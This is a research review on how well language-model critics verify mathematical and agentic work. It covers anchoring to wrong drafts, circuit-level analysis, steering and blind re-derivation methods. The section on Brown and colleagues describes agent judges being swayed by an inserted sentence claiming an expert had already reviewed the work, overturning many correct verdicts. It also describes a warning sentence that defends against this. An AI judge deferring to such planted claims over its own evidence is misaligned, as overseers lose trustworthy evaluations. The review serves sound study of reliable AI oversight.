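Cheng and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from each wrong draft, both when the model had seen the draft and when it hadn't. Across the models, the answers were closer to the draft when the model had seen it. Shared habits between the models and the draft's author can't explain this difference, because they would have made the answers given without seeing the draft just as close.

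The gap remained when Cheng and colleagues deleted the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas from the draft, which might otherwise have explained it. It also remained when they used two drafts and measured the distance to the nearer one. These results are better evidence of anchoring than the accuracy scores are, although closeness to a draft is not harmful in itself. In the example above, a model that borrows most of the draft's structure gets the right answer by changing one sign.

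### Rejecting a draft and still following it

The models might follow a wrong draft because they believe it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with one draft and a prompt that called it incorrect several times, in capital letters, and told the model not to copy its final answer. They also went back to the original runs and picked out those in which the model had itself declared the draft incorrect before solving the problem. For AIME 2024 the results were as follows:

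| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, no label | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Only runs that rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.2% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

Labelling the draft wrong helped the Nemotron and Qwen models somewhat, had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. All five models still scored lower than they did blind, without seeing a draft. In the Game of 24, answers were also closer to the draft than blind answers were, even when the draft was labelled wrong. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the label raised five of six models above their blind scores. This may be partly because the questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out an option.

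Models did better in the runs where they rejected the draft, and the two Nemotron models even did better than when they had seen no draft. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that selecting these runs makes the models look better than they are. It keeps the attempts in which the model had already got something right, and a model probably rejects a wrong draft more often on problems it understands. Even with this advantage, GPT-OSS-20B's own solutions were right only 28.5% of the time after it had correctly rejected the draft, compared with 51.9% when it had seen no draft. A draft can therefore still influence a model's working after the model has correctly rejected it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models use earlier text, but they examined only the models' outputs, not their internal workings.

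The influence can also accumulate. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined, while the most common answer among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

### Two partial remedies

One remedy is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model rewrites the draft, then solves the problem with the rewritten version in view. In the second, it plans a strategy from the problem alone, extracts only the steps of the draft that seem correct and useful for that strategy, then solves the problem with those steps in view.

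On HMMT 2025, rewriting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 20.54% to 62.20%, slightly above its blind score of 58.63%. Extraction raised it to 45.83%. Measuring from 20.54% overstates both gains, because that prompt told the model to check the draft first and neither procedure does. Given the original draft without that instruction, the model scored 42.26%, so extraction added less than four points.

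On the science questions the order was reversed, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring 43.70% with extraction and 33.33% with rewriting, compared with 46.97% blind. Cheng and colleagues think rewriting often fails because the draft also influences the rewriting, whereas extraction starts from a plan made without the draft. Both procedures rely on the model to judge which parts of the draft are sound.

The other remedy is training. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with a wrong draft, the model reviews and rejects the draft, then gives a solution it had written without seeing a draft. This was meant to teach the model to start afresh after finding an error. With a wrong draft in view, its score rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. On all four sets of competition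 problems, the trained model still scored lower than the original model did without a draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

### Why "solve it yourself" does not make a check blind

*Contextual Drag* measures whether models write correct new solutions, not whether they judge drafts correctly, so it gives no miss rate for critics. It also used problems that the best open models solved only some of the time, and a model may rely less on a shown solution when the problem is easy for it. In ordinary use many drafts are correct, so when the only goal is the right answer, a model may gain more from the good drafts than it loses from the bad ones.

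Seeing a draft can help a model solve a problem and still make it a worse critic, because a critic uses its own solution to test the draft. As an invented example, suppose that half of all drafts have the right result. A critic that hasn't seen the draft gets the right result 80% of the time, and when the draft is wrong, it reaches the same wrong result 5% of the time. If its result agrees with the draft's, the chance that the draft is right is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%. Now suppose that a critic that sees the draft matches a right result 95% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. It gets more right results when the draft is correct, but if its result agrees with the draft's, the chance that the draft is right is only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

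A critic told to solve the problem itself first is therefore not blind to the draft if the draft appears earlier in its prompt. The instruction may still be worth giving, since a model that calculates is more likely to notice a mismatch than one that only reads. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models solved the problem themselves after looking for errors, and sometimes after being told that the draft was wrong, and their answers still leaned toward the draft.

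### Evidence does not always protect a verdict

Brown and colleagues tested whether critics that can collect their own evidence resist a misleading suggestion. The critics were agent judges, which are language models that use tools to check another model's work. Depending on the task, they could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The tasks involved software, databases, files and research, but no mathematics, and programs supplied the correct verdicts.

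Brown and colleagues had each judge assess every piece of work three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the instructions, telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently determined either that it met all the requirements or that it did not, whichever contradicted the majority verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if every note misleads |
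|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The rates ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% (36 of 47 verdicts) for Qwen3-235B on database tasks. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Some verdicts would probably have changed if the test had simply been repeated, although taking the majority of three reduces this.

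In one case the task was to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. With it, the judge confirmed the same records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work because the expert had said otherwise. A panel of three models classified 75% of Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's as cases where the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. GPT-OSS-20B had shown the reverse pattern in the competition problems, where it gave a correct verdict on the draft and then a wrong solution. The two Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated for longer. The correlation was weak, at a little over 0.2, and difficult cases may have caused both the longer investigations and the changed verdicts.

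Deference explains much of this. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues gave the judge failed work and a list of possible error types, and claimed that the work contained them. When the claim came from a domain expert, the judge reported 79.8% of the types it had previously left out, compared with 61.9% when the claim had no source and 38.1% when it came from another language model. The source mattered, but even a claim with no source had a large effect. Asking the judge to check for the same errors without claiming they were present had much less effect (22% to 24%).

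The judges saw a verdict rather than a worked solution with a wrong number in it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about critics of mathematics. On four of the five sets of tasks, the note more easily led judges to reject good work than to approve bad work, whereas critics of mathematics have mostly erred by approving bad work. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that a critic can do the right calculation and yet give the wrong verdict if the prompt contains someone else's verdict. A blind derivation does not prevent this unless the critic's final verdict also depends on comparing the results.

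Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6, the judge, from misleading review notes. The most effective was a single sentence warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion, which reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for every requirement only reduced it to 16%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against other kinds. The warning also made the judge less likely to benefit from accurate notes. It corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts after seeing notes without the warning, but only 12% with it.

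## What happens inside a model that reads a wrong sum

Experiments that put a draft in the prompt show that a critic's output leans toward the draft's numbers, but they don't show how the critic computes its verdict. Researchers can examine that computation in small open models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four such models simple additions with wrong results and traced which parts of the models produced the verdict. All four models could do the additions, but they judged the written solutions largely by comparing the numbers printed in them.

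### Layers, heads and circuits

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. It represents each token as a long list of numbers (1,536 in the smallest models tested here) and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to these numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the values that a part of the model produces for a particular text. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

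Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the list at each token separately. A head's attention scores show how much it draws from each earlier token. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, has 28 layers with 12 heads each.

Information moves only upward through a model's layers. An attention head in layer 12 can use what lower layers have computed about any earlier token, but not what layer 20 computes. A result from a higher layer can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it out, because each written token enters at the bottom layer as new text. A model that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before its verdict can therefore use the 13 in every layer, while a model that must give its verdict as the next word can use the sum only in layers above the one that computed it.

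A circuit is a small set of connections between components that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers can find out which components matter by activation patching:

1. They run the model on a solution with an error, which it correctly calls invalid, and save the activations of one component.
2. They run it on the same solution without the error, which it correctly calls valid.
3. They run it on the sound solution again, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.

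If the reply moves toward "invalid", the component influences the verdict. Testing every connection this way takes a great deal of computing, so Bertolazzi and colleagues scored each connection by its approximate effect, which is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the slope of the model's output with respect to that activation. They then added connections to the circuit, highest scores first, until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's difference in output between flawed and sound solutions.

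### Sums that state their result twice

The four models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The problems followed eight templates. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The written solution gives 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model must give its verdict immediately.

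Every problem adds two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum, and every wrong number is another number from 10 to 19. The experimenters put the wrong number in the equation (5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples), in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples) or in both (5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples). They tested the models on pairs of one incorrect and one correct solution, and gave credit for a pair only if the model judged both solutions correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0% on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

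| Place of the wrong number | Phi-3-Mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 89.5% | 87.7% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| Final answer only | 89.4% | 86.4% | 98.5% | 59.0% |
| Both | 41.0% | 12.3% | 3.4% | 12.4% |

The mathematical model went from best to worst. Its scores in the first two rows show that it accepted nearly all the sound solutions, so its 3.4% in the last row means it failed to reject about 96% of the repeated errors.

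All four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to supply the result of the equation themselves, so inability to add does not explain why they missed the errors. Supplying the result is a blind re-derivation of the step, and it would have exposed every one of these errors.

The rows differ in whether a critic can notice a problem without doing the addition. An error in only one place leaves two totals that disagree, and a critic can object to that without knowing which is right. When the error is repeated, the totals match and the critic loses that clue. Repeated errors are also more natural, since an author who works out 5 + 8 as 16 will normally carry the 16 forward.

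### Heads that compare the stated numbers

The circuits for catching errors each contained between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of all connections. Most of these were in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, which is the first place where a model can compare the two totals. The circuits for errors in the equation and errors in the answer overlapped, with at least three quarters of the smaller circuit's connections also belonging to the larger one in every model.

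Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads, which they call consistency heads, that respond to matching digits. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that reads numbers digit by digit. If the equation gives 16 and the answer gives 13, the attention scores are high between the two 1s but not between the 6 and the 3. If both totals are 13, or both are 16, the scores are high for both pairs of digits, so this head's pattern does not distinguish a repeated mistake from a correct solution. Other heads respond most strongly to digits that differ.

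To test whether these heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran each model on solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which only the equation was wrong. Those heads then behaved as if the two totals differed, and accuracy rose considerably in all four models. The researchers also did the same with randomly chosen heads for comparison, and concluded that a few consistency heads are enough to control the verdict.

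The patch gave the models no information about the true sum. They rejected 5 + 8 = 16 because of a disagreement that was not in the text. The experimenters also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the intervention was stronger than a plain copy. The result shows that these heads can change a model's verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute to a verdict without the patch.

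### The sum arrives after the comparison

If the models can add, the correct sum must appear somewhere inside them. Bertolazzi and colleagues used prompts that stopped at the equals sign to look for the circuits that do the addition, and found them mainly in the higher layers.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct sum from the residual stream while the model processed a solution with a repeated error. Because the error was repeated, the correct sum appeared nowhere in the text. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. By the time this model has computed the correct sum, 13, its consistency heads have already compared 16 with 16.

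This suggested an experiment in which the lower layers get the result early. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the experimenters took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. These positions make sense because every total in the test begins with 1, so the mistake is always in the second digit. At the first digit, the upper layers should already contain the 3 that the model would write next.

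Bertolazzi and colleagues report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%. They presumably mean percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed, and a relative gain of 81% would only raise accuracy from 12.4% to about 22%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly. Similar interventions brought large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 but a more modest one in Llama.

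The experiment shows that the models can use the sum if it reaches the lower layers, but it doesn't show that they fail only because they compute it too late. Probes could also read the sum from the middle layers of Phi-3 and, to some extent, of Qwen-2.5-Math. Phi-3 caught the most repeated errors, but Qwen-2.5-Math caught the fewest, so having the sum early is evidently not enough. The architecture also allows a late check, since Qwen-2.5-1.5B has five more layers above layer 22 where it could in principle compare its own sum with the stated one.

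Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that a model can also have a correct answer it doesn't use when it does the sum itself and gets it wrong. In three-digit addition, their probes could read both the model's answer and the correct one from its activations, whether or not the two agreed. Detectors based on this finding predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was correct. Probes trained on simple sums also worked well on written solutions to GSM8K problems that need only addition. When Sun and colleagues used them to choose steps for the model to redo, accuracy improved and few correct answers became wrong. However, the added detector, rather than the model, found the mistakes, and a probe can read information that the model never uses.

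### From one-digit sums to other critics

Evidence from four small models and one kind of problem shows fairly clearly that the models' verdicts depend heavily on whether the stated numbers agree, even though the same models can calculate the correct sum. The probes and the intervention support the inference that the models miss errors because they compute the sum too late, but the exceptions above count against this as a complete explanation.

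The design may also exaggerate the role of comparison. Every template states the total twice, so the experiment doesn't test how the models would judge 5 + 8 = 16 on its own. The experimenters derived the error-detection circuits only from pairs that had a wrong number in one place and that the models had judged correctly. A comparison can catch such errors, so a search based on them will tend to find components that compare. Bertolazzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their approximation may miss parts of a circuit.

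Even so, the results suggest that a critic can correctly reject a solution without calculating anything, because it may only have noticed that two numbers differ. If it gives a verdict without written working, it may have checked only whether the numbers agree, not whether they are correct. In the circle problem, the draft completed the square wrongly, but that step would pass such a check because its numbers agree with those in the later steps. This example applies the results only by analogy, because nobody has traced the circuits involved in completing a square.

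Larger models may behave differently because they have more layers and might finish a one-digit sum early enough to use it, though a harder calculation could still come too late. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave both larger models and harder mathematics to future work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and its experiments include Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Better accuracy alone doesn't show whether this training changes the internal comparison or the working that the model writes.

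Reasoning models differ in a more basic way because they write at length before giving a verdict. Once such a model has written its own result for a step, every layer can use that result, so the order of computation within the stack is no longer an obstacle. This advantage applies only to results the model writes. If it only writes that a line of the draft is correct, it is in much the same position as the small models.

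### Making a critic stricter from the inside

When a critic writes out its review, its internal state also partly determines whether it accepts or challenges a step. VerifySteer, a method published in 2026, changes that state while the critic is working, without retraining it. Its developers found that, at the paragraph break before the critic discusses a step, the hidden state (the contents of the residual stream at one token in one layer) carries a signal of whether the critic will accept or reject that step.

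They found a direction for strictness as follows:

1. The critic checks many drafts in which the location of the first error is known.
2. The developers collect the hidden states from just before the critic wrongly accepts a faulty step, and from just before it rightly rejects one. They identify these passages by their position and by words such as "correct" or "mistake".
3. They average each group and subtract the average for wrong acceptances from the average for right rejections. The difference is the steering direction d.
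4. When the critic checks a new draft, they replace the hidden state h at each paragraph break with h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd)/‖h + αd‖.

α sets the strength of the push, and the rest of the formula keeps the length of h unchanged. A second direction, for leniency, comes from 500 sound drafts and points from wrong rejections to correct acceptances.

The developers tested both directions with Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*. At the best settings, the strict direction reduced misses by 33.3% and the lenient direction reduced false alarms by 56.5%. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because they are the best results from a range of layers and strengths tried on the same problems.

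Pushing toward strictness on every draft catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. VerifySteer therefore has a small classifier estimate from the hidden states whether the draft is likely to be correct. It then pushes toward strictness, toward leniency or not at all, and skips paragraph breaks where the hidden state already points the right way. The developers also tried a more demanding prompt, which told the critic to be as critical as possible and to use "proper verification, recalculation, or reflection". Averaged over the four sets of problems in *ProcessBench*, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

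| Method | First error located | Sound drafts accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 55.2% | 82.2% | 65.9 |
| Demanding prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 |
| Demanding prompt, majority of four reviews | 64.3% | 82.8% | 72.2 |
| Demanding prompt with VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 |

Steering matched the majority vote using about a quarter of the computation. But changing the prompt accounted for more of the improvement than steering did. It isn't clear how much of the prompt's effect came from asking the model to recalculate, since the same prompt also asked for severity.

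Neither method makes up for a lack of mathematical ability. With the demanding prompt, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B located only 16.0% of errors, up from 12.0%, and accepted 60.5% of sound drafts, down from 85.5%. Even with its long written reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B located only 21.5% of errors on *Hard2Verify* when steered, up from 18.0%.

In one of the developers' examples, a critic switches from repeating a calculation to doing it itself. The draft has an equation with 144a² on the right, and incorrectly expands the left-hand side as 196 − 8a² + a⁴. Moving 144a² to the left gives a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0. Without steering, Qwen3-8B repeated this expansion and accepted it. When steered toward strictness, it worked out the expansion itself, obtained a⁴ − 197a² + 196 = 0 and found the error.

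The two results differ only in the coefficient of a². Since −197 = −53 − 144, the left-hand side should have contained −53a² where the draft has −8a². The product (4 − a²)(49 − a²), for example, expands in the required way:

(4 − a²)(49 − a²) = 196 − 4a² − 49a² + a⁴ = 196 − 53a² + a⁴.

Setting this equal to 144a² gives the steered critic's equation, which factors as (a² − 1)(a² − 196) = 0, so a is ±1 or ±14. Substituting a = 1 confirms that root, because 3 × 48 = 144. In the draft's equation, a = 1 would give 1 − 152 + 196 = 45 instead of 0.

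The draft's steps after the faulty expansion are valid. Adding −8 and −144 does give −152, so a critic that only follows the numbers from line to line finds no error in these steps. The steered critic found the mistake by expanding the left-hand side again, but this re-derivation wasn't blind because the draft's result was still in its context.

The developers chose this example and don't count how often steering leads to a fresh calculation. They built the steering direction from acceptances and rejections, so any recalculation is a by-product. Another of their examples shows that an unsteered critic may write out the arithmetic and still accept a faulty step. When checking a problem about bandages, Qwen3-8B wrote x − 16 + 100 − 25 = x + 69 − 25 = x + 44 and reported no error, although the first expression equals x + 59.

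## Re-deriving one step without seeing its result

A critic that recalculates a line can still be biased toward the line's result if that result is in its prompt. SelfCheck, the method behind the circle example, therefore has the model redo each step from a prompt that omits the original step. Miao and colleagues chose this design because GPT-3.5 did poorly when they simply asked it to check a step. They suggest that this request combines too many tasks because the model has to work out what the step does, find what it relies on and judge it in one reply. They add that training text contains less checking than solving, and that a model is likely to repeat its errors when it checks its own work.

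### Four calls for each step

SelfCheck puts every step of a draft through four stages. Each stage is a separate call to the model, and the model has no memory of the earlier calls beyond what a program copies into the new prompt. For step 5 of the circle draft, which gives (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, the stages ran as follows:

| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model replied |
|---|---|---|
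| Target extraction | The problem and steps 0 to 5 | The step completes the square to put the equation into the standard form of a circle |
| Information collection | The problem and steps 0 to 5 | Step 5 follows directly from step 4 |
| Regeneration | Step 4 and the target | (x − 3)² + y² = 9, with centre (3, 0) and radius 3 |
| Comparison | The regenerated step and the draft's step 5 | The two contradict each other, because the centres and radii differ |

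The first two stages must show the model the original step so that it knows what to redo, but they pass on very little. The target has to be a single sentence, and the prompt forbids copying the steps. A program keeps only the numbers of the selected steps and sentences from the model's reply about information. An optional call lists the definitions of variables, which also go into the regeneration prompt. The draft's result can therefore reach the regeneration stage only through the target sentence or these definitions.

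In the comparison, the model must classify the regenerated step as supporting the original, contradicting it or not directly related to it. The prompt includes an instruction to pay special attention to differences in numbers. In the circle example, the comparison takes no algebra because the model only has to recognize that 3 and 3/2 are different.

### Turning step results into a score

SelfCheck combines the results for all the steps into a score w between 0 and 1. If c steps contradict their regenerated versions and u steps are "not directly related" to them, the score is

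w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

A contradiction has a weight of 1 and an unrelated result a weight of 0.3. A draft with neither scores 1. A single contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, which the circle draft would get if all its other steps passed. With one contradiction and one unrelated result, the exponent is 1.3 and the score is 2/(1 + 3.67), or about 0.43.

Supported steps do not raise the score, because Miao and colleagues did not want to reward long drafts. A draft scores 1 whenever the critic raises no objections, even if the critic made the same mistakes as the author, so the score is not a probability.

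The score can be used to weight a vote. A model writes several drafts for a problem, and the program adds up the scores of the drafts that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Two drafts that reach the same answer and score 0.43 each would narrowly beat one that scores 0.85. The score can also be used to filter solutions. On MathQA, a set of middle-school multiple-choice problems, a stricter threshold raised the share of correct solutions among those that passed from 59.4% to 82.2%, though it also rejected more correct ones.

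Another experiment lets us calculate how well the score separates right solutions from wrong ones. A model wrote two solutions to each question. When exactly one was right, choosing at random would pick it half the time. The published accuracies imply that GPT-3.5, checking its own solutions, picked the right one in 70% of these cases on MathQA, 61% on GSM8K and 59% on MATH. GPT-4 did so in 74%, 48% and 67% of cases, although its GSM8K figure rests on only 41 questions. The score did better than chance in most of these comparisons, but it was far from reliable.

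### How much of the gain comes from regeneration

Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler checks on solutions to 100 randomly chosen MathQA questions, using GPT-3.5 throughout. They scored each check by averaging the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected, so a check that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Check | What the critic has when it judges or redoes a step | Score |
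|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | The problem and the complete draft | 55.0% |
| Each step, in a single call | The problem, all earlier steps and the step | 57.2% |
| Direct error check | Selected premises and the step | 63.1% |
| Direct error check with a worked example | Selected premises and the step | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | Selected premises and the target, without the step | 66.7% |

The last three rows compare re-reading and re-deriving most directly, because the critic works from the same premises in all of them. Re-deriving scored 3.6 points higher than the direct check, or 2.5 points higher when the direct check had a worked example. These differences are too small to settle much in a test of this size. With one solution per question, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points. Using several solutions per question would reduce that error, but by less than their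 number suggests, because solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

SelfCheck improved on whole-solution checking by 11.7 points, and 8.1 of those came without any regeneration, from checking one step at a time and giving the critic only that step's premises. Limiting the critic to the premises seems to account for 5.9 points, but the prompt wording changed too. The direct error check prompted the model to look for grounding, reasoning and calculation errors, whereas the single-call check prompted it only to judge whether the step was correct.

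### SelfCheck on GPT-4

In a later test, stronger models had to locate the first error. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, ran SelfCheck on 300 arithmetic drafts from BIG-Bench Mistake and 300 drafts from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems in which people labelled every step. The last row shows their own method, PedCoT.

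| First error correctly located | Arithmetic, GPT-4 | Arithmetic, GPT-4 Turbo | PRM800K, GPT-4 | PRM800K, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no for each step | 42.7% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then verdict | 46.3% | 70.0% | 41.3% | 38.7% |
| Plan, then reasoning and verdict | 47.0% | 77.0% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| SelfCheck | 81.0% | 80.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| PedCoT | 83.0% | 85.3% | 45.3% | 44.3% |

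On arithmetic, SelfCheck nearly doubled GPT-4's score. Tyen and colleagues had always shown GPT-4 the mistaken result, while SelfCheck had it redo each step of the same drafts without seeing that result. However, SelfCheck also narrows the premises, so hiding the result may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3.3 points over the best reading prompt, or 10 drafts out of 300. It may already have been recalculating more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

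On the competition problems, SelfCheck had no clear advantage. It was four drafts behind the best reading prompt with GPT-4 and nine ahead with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 accepted 34% of the flawed drafts with SelfCheck, compared with 24% when it reasoned step by step. Jiang and colleagues think that the model sometimes wrongly summarised the target of a difficult step, so that the regenerated step happened to match a mistaken original. This is plausible, but they did not count such cases. The drafts are also longer, at about 12 steps instead of 5, which makes the first error harder to locate by any method.

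### A direct test of hiding the step

PedCoT makes two calls per step and uses no target. In the first call, the model receives the problem and the earlier steps, and predicts the concepts, approach and calculations in the next step. In the second call, it also receives the actual step and compares it with the prediction under each of those three headings. A contradiction under any heading counts as a mistake.

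Jiang and colleagues then merged the two calls into one, so that GPT-4 had the actual step in view from the start. Location accuracy fell from 83.0% to 74.3% on arithmetic and from 45.3% to 35.0% on PRM800K. Their other percentages can be turned back into counts of misses and false alarms:

| GPT-4 with PedCoT | Step hidden in the first call | Step in view throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: flawed drafts accepted | 9 of 238 | 35 of 238 |
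| Arithmetic: sound drafts rejected | 23 of 62 | 22 of 62 |
| PRM800K: flawed drafts accepted | 39 of 215 | 85 of 215 |
| PRM800K: sound drafts rejected | 23 of 85 | 32 of 85 |

This is better evidence for blind checking than the SelfCheck comparison, because the instructions and earlier steps stayed much the same. On arithmetic, showing the step nearly quadrupled the misses and left false alarms almost unchanged, which is what anchoring would produce. On PRM800K, false alarms also rose. Anchoring doesn't explain that, so some of the harm probably came from giving the model a longer, more complicated task in one call.

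PedCoT's accuracy depended mostly on comparing calculations. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instructions about calculations in a test on a quarter of the drafts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 28.0% on arithmetic and from 46.7% to 32.0% on PRM800K. Removing the part about concepts or the part about the approach lowered accuracy by at most four points.

GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model in these tests, dates from 2023. A reasoning model that already redoes many steps in its own working might gain less from a separate regeneration call. But it redoes those steps with the draft in view, so the check is not blind.

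### Where a regenerated step can mislead

**The target can give the result away.** If the target for step 5 had been "rewrite the equation as a circle of radius 3/2", the regeneration prompt would have contained the draft's mistake, and the critic would have worked toward the number it was supposed to test. SelfCheck guards against this only by telling the model to be brief and not to copy. Miao and colleagues call target extraction extremely accurate but give no figure. PedCoT avoids the problem because its first call has no target, but the model then has to guess what the next step will do. If its guess matches only part of the step, the step still passes.

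**The step has several valid outcomes.** Suppose a draft simplifies 6x = x² + y² to x² − 6x + y² = 0, while the critic gets y² = x(6 − x). Both are right, but a model that compares them by appearance may call them unrelated or even contradictory. Miao and colleagues introduced the third reply for such cases, but the penalties for unrelated results still add up. A sound draft with four of them scores 0.46, below the 0.54 of a draft with one contradiction. Proof steps can vary even more, since two people proving the same claim may share no intermediate line.

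**The draft computes the wrong thing.** A version of the circle solution could find the correct radius of 3 and then end with "the circumference is 2π × 3 = 6π, so the answer is 6π". The target would be to calculate the circumference, the regenerated step would also give 6π, and the comparison would support the step. But the problem asked for the area, which is 9π. Every calculation follows from its premises and the answer has the required form, so conditionally correct steps add up to a correct solution only if each step also has the right target.

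*Learning to Check* (2024) deals with this by having its critic first check whether a step's goal helps to answer the question. The critic treats an unreasonable or redundant goal as an error. It later checks the calculation by applying inverse operations to the result, which amounts to a careful re-reading because it starts from the draft's number.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that self-checking cannot expose an error in a solution's plan. Its method instead derives a relation from the proposed solution and tests whether that relation still holds when the numbers in the question change. The method does not depend on a particular model, but the only published test used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which answered 27.8% of the original questions correctly. Because the model also got most of the altered questions wrong, the method rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions. The method also needs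 numbers that can be changed, so it does not apply to proofs.

SelfCheck supports steps 6 and 7 of the original circle draft because they follow from step 5, which is wrong. This does no harm if the critic has already caught the error in step 5, but if it hasn't, the later checks won't catch it either.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) proposes judging each claim using only the earlier claims that the critic found sound. In the circle draft, rejecting step 5 would leave step 6 without the equation it needs, so step 6 would fail too. But a false alarm can spread in the same way, by removing a true premise that later sound steps need.

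A wrong step may also seem consistent with everything before it and cause trouble only later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* therefore adds a check in the other direction, which tests whether the next part of the draft follows coherently from the current one. If the two checks disagree, the critic breaks that part of the draft into smaller steps and examines it again.

### Giving the critic fewer premises

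Several later methods select premises as SelfCheck does but show the critic the step itself. Researchers can therefore use them to measure the effect of a short context separately from the effect of a blind calculation.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, a model first lists the premises of each step, which are just enough earlier steps to verify it. The critic then checks each step on its own for mathematical errors and checks whether it logically conflicts with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and labels a step an "accumulation error" if it is sound but one of its premises is wrong. Steps 6 and 7 of the circle draft should get this label.

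The experimenters compared this method with a critic that had the problem and all the earlier steps. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the drafts. The figures below give the average share of steps that each critic labelled correctly on MATH problems.

| Critic | Drafts with wrong answers: all earlier steps | Drafts with wrong answers: premises only | Drafts with right answers: all earlier steps | Drafts with right answers: premises only |
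|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 70.1% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.2% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 70.9% | 96.2% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 52.2% | 90.6% | 51.0% |

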